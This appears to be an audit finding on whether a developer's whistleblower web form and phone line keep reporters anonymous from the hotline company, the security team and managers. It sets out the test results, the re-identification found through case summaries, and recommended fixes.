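> We tested the developer's web form and phone line from 2 to 27 March, using twelve marked reports from company devices and twelve from personal ones. The claim of anonymity was supported for the *hotline company*, with one exception. The firewall kept network addresses for seven days instead of the promised 24 hours, but the company corrected this and a second test confirmed the change. We found no other addresses or phone numbers after 24 hours, including in a restored backup. For the *security team*, the claim was supported only for personal devices. Company records identified the sender of all twelve reports from company devices and none of the twelve from personal devices used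 outside the office. For *managers*, the claim was not supported. Using case summaries and a staff list, our test team identified the author in 6 of 20 groups of ten, and chance alone would produce a result this good about 1% of the time. Four of the six correct guesses relied on dates in the summaries. In 3 of the 11 past cases we read, compliance staff had sent the reporter's exact words to a manager of the team concerned. We could not conclude whether anyone had *searched for reporters*, because the log showed no such search but had recorded only two of our three test searches. We also cannot rule out suspicions that nobody recorded. The developer may tell staff that the channel hides their identity from the hotline company and the security team if they use a personal device outside the office, but it should not describe the channel as anonymous toward managers. It should remove dates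 and original wording from case summaries, repair the search log and repeat these tests within six months. This finding expires after a year, or immediately if the developer changes its hotline company.
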